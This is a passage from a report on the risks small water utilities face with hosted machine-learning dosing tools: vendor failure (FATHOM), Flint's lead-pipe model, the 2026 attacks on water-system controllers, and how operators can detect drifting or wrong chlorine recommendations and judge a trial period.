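Past spending also discourages utilities from changing systems. Adams asked water managers and operators, mostly in Ohio, to rate barriers to new technology from one to ten. Prior investment scored 7.07, second to cybersecurity at 8.25 and slightly above lack of funding. The survey did not measure lock-in directly, but it suggests that utilities are reluctant to abandon a system they have already paid for, even before they consider the cost of moving the data.

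Finally, staff may no longer know the older method. Campbell's superintendent said operators used the tool "constantly" once they understood it, and preferred it to a spreadsheet. A good tool should have this effect, but it also gives operators less practice working without it.

### FATHOM, 2019

FATHOM, an Arizona company, ran billing, call centres and remote meter reading for water utilities. Its customers lost access to its cloud platform for billing and meter data at short notice. The platform was not a machine-learning tool and had no part in treating water, but a utility that relies on a hosted service for dosing advice could lose it just as suddenly.

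On Saturday 9 November 2019, FATHOM emailed its customers that it was going out of business. In a webinar the following Tuesday, it told them that services could end as early as 30 November, three weeks after the email, according to a city press release in Kennedale News' *Fathom going out of business* (2019). Jon Corwin, general manager of the utility company Global Water Resources, said that moving to a replacement typically takes at least six months, as InMaricopa's *Global Water still transitioning after FATHOM collapse* reports. FATHOM later extended its services into mid-December.

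Reports differ on how many customers Fathom had. InMaricopa gives 16, Bluefield Research's *Fathom's Fall Undercuts Strides in Digital Water* (2019) estimates 28 municipal clients, and Larson's *Rutland city surprised after water billing vendor folds* gives about 30.

What the utilities lost depended on how much they had handed over to their vendor. Copperas Cove, Texas, owned its meters but not the software that read them. The city manager warned residents that the city would not be able to see who had paid until it had a new system (Fholer, *Copperas Cove holds town hall meeting on utilities*). The city then expected to send no bills for up to six weeks (Fholer, *City of Copperas Cove, FATHOM split complete*). Replacement billing software cost $138,790 to set up and $69,814 a year, and the city needed separate contracts for printing bills and reading meters.

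Rutland, Vermont, had signed a 15-year contract with FATHOM, the only bidder, and was 85 percent done replacing its meters. Wilmington, Ohio, had installed about 3,000 of its 5,000 new meters but could keep billing as before, according to the Wilmington News Journal. Kennedale had agreed in August to leave FATHOM and have the city of Arlington do its billing, so it only had to speed up a switch that was already under way.

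Copperas Cove's water kept flowing because FATHOM had never controlled it. A city can send bills six weeks late, but a treatment plant needs the right chlorine dose all the time. If a utility lost a closed-loop dosing tool, it would have to return to its old setpoints immediately, however much notice the vendor had given before closing.

Global Water Resources should have been in the best position to foresee the closure. It had created FATHOM, sold it in 2013 and kept an indirect stake of about 7 percent. Global Water Resources' *Form 8-K* (2019), a filing to the US financial regulator, records that the company wrote that stake down to zero in the second quarter of 2019. Yet in September it signed an amended contract for FATHOM's services until the end of 2026.

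After the announcement, Global Water Resources alleged that FATHOM had failed to provide customer data required by their contract. It sued on 21 November, and on 1 December a court ordered FATHOM not to withhold the data. Global Water Resources completed its initial move to new suppliers on 23 December. It had a contingency plan, hired 12 former FATHOM employees and expected its costs to stay about the same. A small utility might have had the same contractual right to its data, but without a lawyer or spare staff it would have struggled to enforce that right in ten days.

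### Flint's lead-pipe model

A utility can lose the use of a tool that is still available, as happened in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city switched its water source to the Flint River without treating the water properly, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The city then had to find and replace its lead service lines, the pipes that connect buildings to the mains, but its records were incomplete and often wrong.

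Researchers, mostly from the University of Michigan, built a model to predict which homes had lead lines. It used gradient boosting, like the Georgia chlorine model, and drew on property records, old maps and water tests. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) explains that the model also selected some dig sites to reduce its uncertainty. The crews' findings were then added to the data for the next round of predictions.

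A small city team used the model through 2017. In 2018 AECOM, a large engineering firm, took over and stopped using it. The city returned to the model in 2019. The table combines counts from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) and BlueConduit's *MLive* (2019). BlueConduit now sells the model, and its piece summarises a local news report. "Lead" includes galvanised steel lines, which the city also replaced.

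| Period | How the city chose digs | Homes checked | Lead found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mostly with the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
| 2018 | Without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% |
| Part of 2019 | With the model, plus other homes | 3,863 | 1,413 | 36.6% |

For 2019, the model's supporters usually give a higher figure, 64 percent, which is the share of homes on the model's priority list where crews found lead. Crews found lead at only 3 percent of the other homes they checked. If both rates refer to the same 3,863 homes, about 2,100 were on the list and 1,700 were not. Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019) also gives a higher figure for 2017, a success rate of 80 to 82 percent, but the rate for the whole year was about 70 percent.

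Dropping the model was only one reason the rate of finding lead fell in 2018. The mayor wanted digging in every ward, and later at every house on selected blocks, partly because residents complained when crews did a neighbour's house and not theirs. Many of the easiest lead lines to find were also gone, but that alone cannot explain a rate as low as 15 percent. The City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* gives final totals of about 31,930 addresses excavated and 11,600 lines replaced. Subtracting the earlier work leaves roughly 22,000 unchecked addresses at the start of 2018, of which about 5,100 had lines that crews later replaced. Choosing among those addresses at random would have found lead about 23 percent of the time, so the 2018 programme did worse than chance.

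From January to August 2018, crews found lead at 156 of the 163 homes they checked in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most remaining lead, and at 46 of the 1,220 they checked in the Second Ward. The model also correctly identified the five precincts with the most digs that year as poor places to look for lead, although its estimates of the exact numbers were not especially accurate. Its predictions imply about 300 lead lines in those precincts, while crews found about 130.

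Webb and colleagues, who built the model, estimate the cost of digging in the wrong places. A replacement costs $5,000 and a dig that finds no lead costs $3,000, so if *r* is the share of digs that find lead, each line replaced costs 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/*r* − 1) dollars. This gives about $6,300 at the 2017 rate and $22,000 at the 2018 rate. The second figure is probably too high, since crews did some of the 2018 checks with water jets for $300 or less. The city eventually dug almost everywhere, including at 18,950 addresses with copper lines, so better predictions would have saved little digging in the long run. Their main benefit would have been getting new pipes to families with lead ones sooner.

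The model lapsed partly because nobody ensured that the next contractor, AECOM, received it. The old team's contract ended in October 2017, but AECOM did not sign until 28 December, so the two never overlapped. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said in a court declaration that he sent AECOM's project manager five emails between January and May 2018 and got no answer. The manager said AECOM had only a "heat map" of the city, while Schwartz said the researchers had offered a probability for every address. The city resumed using the model after a legal settlement in March 2019, according to BlueConduit.

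Flint's experience is relevant to small utilities, although the city is far too large to count as one and volunteers, not a vendor, built the model. Small utilities also rely on outside engineers and may change them when a contract ends. If only the contractor knows how to use a tool, the next contractor can drop it without the utility noticing. In Flint, every dig showed whether the prediction was right, and an environmental group had reason to check because of its court case. A town whose new contractor stopped using a dosing model would probably have no such direct test of the predictions and no outside group with a reason to check.

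### What vendors offer in return

Vendors argue that hosting gives utilities skills and maintenance they could not otherwise afford. The vendor of FLOWatch, a water-plant platform, says in a proposal published by Webb County, Texas (2018) that its recurring fee reduces or removes the need for expensive setup and for maintaining hardware and software. Hach says it tests Claros for security flaws, installs patches and encrypts customers' data. It also cites Microsoft's commitment to keep its major cloud services running at least 99.95 percent of the time, which allows about four and a half hours of downtime a year. That commitment doesn't cover Hach's own software or a utility's internet connection.

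The argument for relying on a vendor is strong for computers and security. A one-operator utility that ran its own server would probably not patch it on time, and Werlinsky (2025), in *Why Digital Solutions Still Struggle To Gain Traction At Utilities*, notes that most American utilities have no dedicated IT team. Running things in-house also doesn't guarantee good service. Copperas Cove's manager acknowledged that the city's own billing had frustrated many customers before FATHOM took over.

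The argument is weaker for oversight. Pham points out that relying on vendors for expertise can limit transparency and trust. A vendor can look after a server without anyone at the plant understanding it, but somebody there still has to know what a reasonable dose looks like. Buyers can easily miss this difference when a vendor offers to handle everything. Millington, Tennessee, chose FATHOM for its managed service and "turn-key" metering, according to FATHOM's *Millington set to become a leader in Tennessee Smart Infrastructure*. The project was due to start in April 2019, seven months before FATHOM announced its closure.

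### Contract terms that reduce dependence

Werlinsky, a consultant who helps vendors sell to utilities, lists ten questions for buyers. Several could become contract terms. They cover whether the utility can export its data in a standard format, who owns the data, what happens if the vendor fails or another company buys it, how quickly support will respond, and how the vendor will help pass on knowledge when staff retire.

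Data export is probably the easiest term for a small buyer to get. Muniworth Innovations, which sells hosted software for calculating municipal services (not a machine-learning tool), offered the small city of Tenino, Washington, terms under which the customer owns its data and keeps the originals on its own servers. But Global Water Resources found that a right to export at the end of the contract is not enough. Downloading the data every month, while the vendor is still in business and responsive, is safer.

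Neither Werlinsky's list nor WaterISAC's alert includes notice of model changes. A useful clause would require the vendor to give the date of each change, explain it, and show what the old and new models would have recommended for the utility's water over the past month. Vendors that already send release notes could do this with little extra work.

Both also omit escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it if the vendor fails. For a hosted model, the copy would have to include the source code, the fitted model and instructions for running it. Even then, a town with one operator would need to hire someone to get it working. Escrow therefore makes more sense for a group of utilities than for one small buyer. A small buyer would get more from exit help, in which the vendor promises to keep the service running for a fixed period and assist with the move, though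 a bankrupt vendor may not keep that promise.

It is unclear how much a small utility can negotiate, but the available examples suggest not much. Customers accept Hach's terms by using the service, and those terms override any conflicting terms from the customer. Rutland had only one bidder. Copperas Cove's attorney did not review the FATHOM contract before the city signed it, and later told the manager that the legal team would never have approved it. Shared purchasing may give small buyers more influence, and BlueConduit already sells through Sourcewell, a purchasing cooperative.

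Good terms can also be hard to enforce. The WEB Water Development Association, a rural system in South Dakota, sued Mueller Systems, alleging that metering software had never worked as promised. Mueller denied breaching the contract and cited warranty exclusions for causes such as misuse and "improper environment", according to The Dakota Scout's *Rural water system alleges billing, metering fiasco in lawsuit*. Asking other customers beforehand costs less than going to court, but it did not protect Wilmington, whose public works director had heard "glowing reviews" of FATHOM from several cities that used it.

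Some protections need little or no cooperation from the vendor. An operator can save the tool's recommendations alongside the readings. The operator can also write a manual procedure that lists the usual doses for clear and muddy water, the steps for switching the tool off, and the integrator's phone number. Running the plant from that procedure for a day every few months would show whether it works and give a new operator practice choosing a dose.

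## What happens when remote access goes wrong?

A small utility's equipment is often spread over several sites, such as a well, a tank and a booster pump, and one operator may look after all of it. With a remote connection, that operator can check the tank level from home at 2 a.m. and start a pump without driving to it, and an integrator hours away can repair a PLC program the same day. Staff monitor operations remotely at 70 percent of community systems, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity & Emergency Management Spring 2025 Survey Results* (2025).

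Many of the smallest systems presumably have no SCADA to connect. In *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity Survey*, Hildick-Smith, Bulbul and Celona report that 22 of the 35 systems serving 3,300 people or fewer answered "N/A" when asked whether they needed remote access to their SCADA.

A hosted machine-learning tool also needs a connection to the plant, unless the operator types in the readings. In advisory mode, the connection only has to carry readings to the vendor. In closed-loop mode, it also has to carry setpoints back, so it must let a computer outside the plant change how the plant runs.

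### The attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted the control equipment of more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) says that Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems and said all were operating safely. By 30 July the FBI had reports from at least seven states. Operators lost the ability to monitor their equipment and in some cases to control it, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Some utilities had flooding, and some lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

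The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued an alert the same day, saying that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* that one of the notices was in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where a pump station failed in the middle of the night. Many experts suspected hackers linked to Iran, but by mid-August the government had not officially blamed anyone.

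CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector nationwide during July, in guidance that Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, dates to 21 August. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) counts these systems as utilities, but one utility can have many systems. The city of Plymouth, Minnesota, alone had compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. A targeted system also did not necessarily stop working. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) explains that Minnesota officials counted a community as affected once investigators had confirmed malicious activity, even if its water service continued as normal. Nobody has published the number of utilities that lost control of a pump or valve.

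SecureWorld also reports that CISA knew of targeting in at least 12 states and saw no significant disruption in any of them. This is hard to reconcile with CISA's own alert about boil-water notices, unless "significant" means a long loss of service or harm to people.

According to the FBI and EPA, the damage at each utility depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, which model it was, what function it supported, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Changing the first three requires spending money on equipment, but staff can get better at manual operation by practising if the plant has hand controls.

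### Braham

Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents and two public works employees. On the morning of 27 July, a plant operator noticed that the water tower needed refilling but the well was not running. The plant had power, but, as Mayor Nate George told MPR News, "there was no controls". At about 9:30 the city announced that the plant was offline for an unknown reason, and a few hours later it identified the cause as a cyberattack, according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). Meanwhile, the city asked residents to limit water use so the tower would not run dry.

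McLaughlin reports that workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), citing CBS News, instead reports that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant. Both accounts could be true if the crew ran the pump by hand first and restored the controls afterwards.

Accounts of how long the repair took range from 90 minutes to most of a day, mainly because they timed different things. MPR News and CBS both report that the system was running again within an hour and a half. Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattack Targets Dozens of Minnesota Water Systems* (2026) says the plant was offline for nearly two hours, and McLaughlin writes of "a couple of hours", so the repair probably took between 90 minutes and two hours. Stengle and Tucker's "few hours" refers to the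 request to save water, which the city would sensibly have kept in place until the tower began to refill. Carlson's *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems* (2026) says only that the water was back by Monday night, which is consistent with all of these accounts.

None of these accounts establishes when the well stopped. In Plymouth, the sewage pumping stations went offline at about 12:30 a.m., according to CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026). If Braham's controls failed at the same time, the well had been off for about nine hours before the city's first announcement. Braham's tower usually holds enough water for two days, so residents never lost service. But a full tower makes this kind of fault easier to miss, because the taps keep running.

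Returning to normal took much longer than the repair. A week later the plant was still off the internet, and staff were running it "manually instead of remotely" (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026). They had to be inside the plant to change anything. "Manually" may only mean that they used the automatic controls on site, which is easier than running a plant without automatic controls.

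The attackers could not change the chemical doses. Kevin Stahl, the city administrator, told Carlson that "you physically have to be in the plant to change chemical feed rates". A hosted closed-loop dosing tool would remove that protection, since it works by changing the dose from outside the plant. An integrator could program the PLC to reject any dose outside a safe range, but at least one organisation told the FBI that somebody had altered the programs in its PLCs. A physical limit, such as a chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, would still work if the PLC's program were altered.

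There is no sign that a machine-learning model was involved in the attacks at any of the utilities. The attacks are still relevant because a utility whose hosted model goes down also has to run without something it normally relies on. Braham's very small staff managed this when they had to restart a pump and had two days of water in the tower. They did not have to choose a chemical dose, because the old feed rates were still in place. An operator who lost a dosing tool while the river was in flood would have a harder job and less time.

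Braham's experience also offers little evidence of whether staff would notice a bad recommendation. When a well stops, the tower level falls and somebody eventually notices, but if a model recommends too little chlorine, the pumps keep running and the screen looks normal. Being able to run the plant by hand helps only once staff realise they need to.

### How the larger cities coped

Plymouth has about 80,000 residents, far too many for its utility to count as small. The city disconnected its equipment from outside networks and switched to fully manual operation, an effort its public works director called "all hands on deck". Crews drove to the towers and pumping stations to check that they were working. *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (City of Plymouth, 2026) reports that the city restored the connections on Tuesday afternoon, with no effect on water levels or quality.

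Plymouth had 16 affected sites. If one operator visited them all and spent 20 minutes on each, including the drive, a single round would take more than five hours. Few small utilities have that many sites, but even four would take 80 minutes a round, and the operator would have to repeat the round later in the day. A utility that installed remote controls because it was short of staff may not have the time to operate its sites manually, even if its staff have the skill.

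South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their water running by hand. Carlson could identify only four of the 30 or more systems, these two plus Plymouth and Braham, because the state treats the other names as nonpublic. The four accounts rely heavily on city officials who were trying to reassure residents, and there is no public evidence of whether the other systems coped as well.

### Connections that nobody recorded

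In its July alert, CISA warned that attackers were also targeting cellular modems installed by operators, vendors or integrators. Some of these modems may not appear in the utility's records, so even utilities with mature security programmes should check what is connected. An integrator might install a modem to avoid a long drive and not tell the utility, or tell only an operator who has since retired.

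Incomplete records were common well before 2026. According to the Water Sector Coordinating Council's *Water and Wastewater Systems Cybersecurity 2021 State of the Sector* (2021), 30.5 percent of the 606 water and wastewater utilities that answered a survey in April 2021 had identified all their networked control equipment, and another 22.5 percent were working on it. About 19 percent left the security of that equipment mainly to outside vendors. The smallest utilities may have nobody else to do it. Some participants in a training pilot described themselves as "the only employee", and others relied entirely on outside IT vendors, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*.

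A small utility can start a list of its remote connections by walking round its sites and looking for modems and antennas. It can also check its phone bills, since every cellular modem needs a data plan. The bills won't show modems whose plans the vendor pays for, so the operator has to ask the vendor about those, preferably in writing. A new machine-learning tool should go on the list too, with the name of whoever can connect through it and instructions for disconnecting it.

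When many utilities use the same vendor, they can all have the same weakness. The FBI and EPA noted that several victims had similar networks that third parties had set up, so an attack that worked on one could work on others. This makes WaterISAC's advice about keeping a copy of the PLC code more important. If Braham did restart from a backup, somebody had a usable copy readily available. If the only copy had been with an integrator, the city might have had to wait while many of that integrator's other customers were also asking for help.

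In an unrelated breach that summer, hackers got into the files of Micro-Comm, a small Kansas company that makes PLCs for water utilities and can connect to its devices remotely. The company discovered the breach on 31 July, The Jerusalem Post reported. A ransomware group later published what it said were nearly 850,000 of the files. A co-owner said they contained no customer passwords and nothing about the company's remote access, and there is no evidence that the hackers reached any water system. Micro-Comm still advised its customers to change their passwords. At a utility with one operator, even this precaution depends on someone reading the vendor's newsletter and knowing which passwords to change.

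### Discovery Bay, 2021

The danger can also come from a vendor's former employee. Discovery Bay, California, has about 15,000 residents, somewhat above the limit for a small utility, but it depended on a contractor as many small utilities do. A Massachusetts company ran its treatment plant, and one of the company's technicians maintained the instruments and control computers from July 2016 to December 2020.

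A technician at the Discovery Bay water treatment plant set up remote access to its network from a personal computer while employed there, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility* (2023). In January 2021, after resigning, the technician used that access to remove the main software on the plant's control network. The software protected the water pressure, filtration and chemical levels. A federal grand jury charged the technician in June 2023.

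The technician pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him on 8 May 2024, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Man gets home confinement for cyber attack*. St. Clair (2024) reports in *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay's water supply sentenced* that he received six months of home confinement and 36 months of probation, with $44,250 in restitution. Prosecutors described a potential threat to the community's health and safety, not actual harm to customers.

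Hildick-Smith and colleagues recommend that utilities promptly disable the computer accounts of staff who leave. This is harder when the person works for a contractor, because the utility may not hear about the departure or know what access the person had. A contract could require the contractor to list everyone who can connect and to report any departure within a day. The same clause would suit a hosted machine-learning tool, whose support staff may be able to connect to many plants they have never visited.

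### How often do utilities practise manual operation?

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey that Massachusetts sent to about 1,600 public water systems in December 2021, of which 105 replied. Six said they practised running all or part of the system manually every week, 14 monthly, 6 quarterly, 15 annually and 20 "other". About a quarter of respondents therefore practised at least quarterly. Hildick-Smith and colleagues do not break these frequencies down by system size, but they report that systems serving 3,300 people or fewer were less likely to be able to run everything manually. They were somewhat surprised and suggested that the smaller systems may have saved money by buying less flexible controls.

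These numbers probably overstate how much utilities practice manual operation. Only 35 of the state's roughly 1,300 systems of that size replied, and Hildick-Smith and colleagues think those were the ones most interested in security. Some may have counted days when the controls broke down and staff had to run the system by hand. Others may have counted pressing buttons on a local panel that still relied on a PLC, even though those buttons might do nothing if an attacker had disabled the PLC. On the other hand, some small utilities told the state that they could not complete the survey because they had no computer systems, and they presumably run by hand every day.

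A more recent survey found that in 2024, 61 percent of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could run without their usual control screens, while 39 percent either could not or were unsure (Parsons, 2025, *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management*). The published summary does not separate small utilities from large ones. A facility that passed one test several years ago would count among the 61 percent, even if the people who took part have since left.

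FlaWARN's *Back to Basics* (2022), from a network of Florida utilities that help each other in emergencies, warns that operators at plants that have long run on SCADA may not know "what manual operation truly is". It recommends starting with "what-if" discussions and limited scenarios, not a full shutdown of SCADA, and inviting experienced operators to show newer ones how to run the plant by hand. Starting small is sensible because a botched drill can itself cut pressure or spoil the treatment. A utility with a dosing tool could begin by having the operator choose a dose before looking at the tool's recommendation. This is safe because the water still gets whichever dose the operator judges better.

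Practising manual operation only helps if the equipment can be run by hand. If a pump has no hand switch, the utility has to pay to have one fitted. ASIS International reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has proposed that Congress put at least $3 billion into a cybersecurity grant programme for states and towns. Part of the money would go towards replacing old water controls and making manual operation safer.

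### Operators who refuse remote links

Some operators avoid the problem by not connecting their plants. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin, "I love technology", but said he had purposely kept remote access out of his own wastewater system because updating and securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. The same reasoning applies to small drinking water plants.

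Going without remote access is reasonable for a plant that somebody visits every day. The operator gets regular practice with the local controls, and nobody can change a setpoint from another country. The drawback is that a pump that fails at 10 p.m. may stay off until morning, and an operator with several sites has to drive to each one. An alarm that phones the operator when a tank runs low would solve part of this problem without letting anyone control the plant from outside. Hildick-Smith and colleagues suggest that some utilities with SCADA but no remote access may already use such alarms.

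A utility that refuses a remote link cannot use hosted closed-loop control or any advisory tool that needs live readings. It can still use models if operators type in the readings, as they do in Campbell, Ohio. This is slower, but a person sees every reading before it goes into the model.

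## How can an operator tell that a recommendation is wrong?

A wrong chlorine dose can leave the screen looking normal, so an operator can catch it only by comparing the recommendation with information produced independently of the tool. Which comparison works depends on how the model went wrong.

### How models fail in a small plant

Sensors drift as dirt builds up on a probe or a reagent ages, and the readings become a little less accurate each week. In one respect drift is worse than a breakdown, because both the operator and the software can detect a missing reading. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, tested a model on two years of data from a full-scale Danish wastewater plant, with 43 percent of the readings missing. When they also simulated sensor outages in the recent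 history that the model starts from, its error rose by at most 10 percent. This suggests that the model can tolerate gaps in the data, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a sensor that keeps sending wrong numbers.

The source water can also become unlike anything in the training data. Gradient boosting, used in both the Georgia chlorine model and Flint's pipe model, handles this badly. If the muddiest day in the records had a turbidity of 45 units, none of the model's decision trees will contain a test for anything higher, so the model treats 45 and 300 alike. The recommended dose then stops rising even as the river gets muddier. An operator can ask the vendor for the highest and lowest value of each input in the training data and tape the list to the screen. When a reading falls outside those limits, the recommendation is little better than a guess.

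Changes to the plant can have the same effect. *Optimize Operations with Machine Learning* (Bilyk, FitzGerald and Roostaei, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts flow in a sewer system. If the utility builds a storage tank upstream, somebody has to retrain the model, because the flow no longer responds to rain as it used to. A small drinking water plant might add a second well or switch coagulants, and the vendor may not find out unless the operator mentions it.

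Many small plants also have too few records of their own. Bilyk and colleagues' engineering consultancy, Hazen and Sawyer, built a model to forecast storm flows at a large wastewater plant in Raleigh, North Carolina. The model has 77 inputs, and the consultants fitted it to six years of data that included only 38 storms. Each storm produces many readings, but readings from the same storm resemble each other, so the model had only 38 examples of how storms differ. A town whose operator records turbidity once each morning collects 365 readings a year, most of them from days when the water was easy to treat. *Hybrid machine learning model for disinfectant dosing in small-scale water treatment*, from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, deals with this shortage of data and also uses gradient boosting.

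A vendor can also change the model without telling anyone. If the tool accepts typed readings, as the one in Campbell does, the operator can test for this without the vendor's help. The operator saves the readings and recommendations from ten past days and enters the same readings again each month. If the recommendations differ, the model or its settings have changed. If the tool takes its readings directly from the plant, the vendor would have to rerun the saved readings and send the results.

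Finally, a model can work as its designers intended and still give bad advice if its target leaves out something that matters. Bilyk and colleagues describe a controller for the air blowers at a wastewater plant that learns from rewards and penalties based on oxygen and ammonia levels. Energy use counts only if somebody adds a penalty for it. Similarly, a chlorine tool that aims for a residual of 0.8 milligrams per litre as water leaves the plant does not account for chlorine lost by the time the water reaches a dead-end main. Every check at the plant would show the tool working properly, so the operator would have to test the water at the far end of the pipes to find the problem.

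### A worked example

The plant in this example is invented and its numbers are illustrative. It treats 0.25 million gallons (about 950,000 litres) a day and adds chlorine at a dose of 2.0 milligrams per litre. Substances in the water use up 1.2 of that, which operators call the chlorine demand, and the remaining 0.8 is the residual. American operators calculate the daily feed in pounds:

feed = flow × dose × 8.34 = 0.25 × 2.0 × 8.34 = 4.17 pounds a day

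The flow is in millions of gallons a day, and 8.34 is the weight of a gallon of water in pounds.

A closed-loop tool at this plant is set to hold the residual at 0.8, using an analyser that measures the residual continuously. The analyser starts to read 0.4 too high. The screen shows 1.2, so the tool cuts the dose until the screen shows 0.8 again. The dose is then 1.6, and the true residual is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

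| | Before the fault | After the tool responds |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dose (mg/L) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| True chlorine demand (mg/L) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| True residual (mg/L) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Residual on the screen (mg/L) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chlorine feed (pounds a day) | 4.17 | 3.34 |

*Illustrative figures. In a real plant the demand would change slightly with the dose.*

The water now has half the residual it should have, and the reading on the screen is the same as before.

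A hand-held test reveals the fault in about five minutes. The operator takes a sample from the point where the analyser draws its water, adds a reagent that turns pink if chlorine is present, and puts the vial in a small meter. The meter reads 0.4 and the screen reads 0.8. That gap is too large to be ordinary scatter in the test, but hand-held tests can also be wrong, usually because of old reagent or a dirty vial, so it makes sense to repeat the test before changing anything.

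An operator can also check the level in the chlorine solution tank, though a change takes longer to show there. Suppose the tank is two feet across and the solution contains one pound of chlorine per gallon, about the strength of the bleach that utilities buy. The level used to fall by about 15 inches a week, and now it falls by about 12. An operator who marks the level every Monday would see the difference.

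The tank level is easy to misread. An operator who calculates the dose from it will get 1.6 milligrams per litre, which matches the screen because the pump is delivering the dose the tool set. The possible sign of an error is that the plant is using 20 percent less chlorine than last week. Cleaner water could also cause that drop, so the operator has to ask whether the river has changed enough to explain it.

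The operator can do a quicker version of this check using only the screen. Dose minus residual should equal the chlorine demand, which was 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. The figures on the screen now give 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. If demand seems to have fallen by a third while temperature and turbidity have stayed the same, the operator should suspect the analyser.

A second model would not help if it used the same analyser, because it would receive the same false reading and probably agree with the first. If two checks each miss a tenth of bad doses and fail independently, both will miss only one bad dose in a hundred. But if both rely on one faulty analyser, both may miss every bad dose it causes. A model that predicted the residual from the dose, temperature and turbidity alone could catch the fault, because it would predict about 0.4 when the screen showed 0.8. It would lose this advantage if the vendor refitted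 it to records from the faulty analyser.

Real drift is often gradual, so it is harder to see. If the analyser reads too high by an amount *d*, the tool settles at a dose of 2.0 − *d* and the true residual is 0.8 − *d*, while the screen still shows 0.8. If *d* grows by 0.02 milligrams per litre a day, the tool lowers the dose by about 1 percent a day, which few operators would question, and after 40 days the water has no residual at all. Comparing today's dose with last month's would reveal the decline, which an operator would probably miss by comparing it only with yesterday's.

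### What a trial period can prove

Before relying on a tool, a utility can run it in advisory mode and check its recommendations. Even if the checks find no bad recommendations, the tool may still make some. If a share *p* of all recommendations are bad, the chance of finding none in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate, approximately 3/*n*.

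If an operator checks 30 recommendations and finds no errors, the tool's error rate could still be as high as 10 percent, or three bad doses a month if the tool recommends one a day. A year of daily checks with no errors lowers that limit to 0.8 percent, or about three bad doses a year. If the operator finds one bad recommendation in 30 checks, the limit is about 15 percent.

The formula assumes that every check would catch a bad recommendation. If the operator's check catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Thirty readings from one calm afternoon are not independent, and even daily checks are not entirely so, because a fault or a spell of bad weather can last a week. A trial covers only one version of the model, so the count should start again after an update.

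The biggest weakness of a trial is that it can miss rare conditions. If Raleigh's 38 storms in six years are typical, a 30-day trial there has about a 60 percent chance of including no storm. A year-long trial has an 82 percent chance of missing a flood that comes once in five years. Raleigh ran its model in test mode from December 2019 and finished the project in July 2020. Bilyk and colleagues report that at least eight major storms followed, and that the model predicted them well in advance. That is a good record, though it comes from the firm that built the model. Even with no misses in eight storms, the failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent (the exact formula is better than 3/*n* for so few checks).

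Old records can partly make up for storms that the trial missed. The vendor can run the model on readings from past floods to see what it would have recommended, as long as nobody used those readings to fit the model. Bilyk and colleagues describe the usual practice as fitting a model to 75 or 80 percent of the data and testing it on the rest. If the vendor picks the test days at random, most will fall next to a training day with almost the same water, and the model will look more accurate than it is. A fairer test holds back whole storms or the most recent few months.

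A trial also needs a baseline to compare the tool with. Simethy and colleagues compared their model with "persistence", a forecast that assumes nothing will change, and found that the model did better for ammonium, nitrate and oxygen. A chlorine tool should do better than leaving the dose alone. At a plant that pumps steady water from a deep well, yesterday's dose is right nearly every day, so a tool could pass daily checks for a year without having learned anything useful.

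An operator can check a recommended dose even on days when nobody follows it. If the operator doses chlorine at 2.0 and a hand-held test finds a residual of 0.8, the chlorine demand was 1.2, so a recommended dose of 1.5 would have left only 0.3. The utility should define a bad recommendation before the trial, for example as any dose that would have left a residual below 0.5 or above 1.5, so that it isn't tempted to excuse near misses afterwards.

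### Do explanations help?

Some software can show how much each reading contributed to a recommendation. If operators could reliably spot bad advice from these explanations, they could skip some of the slower checks.

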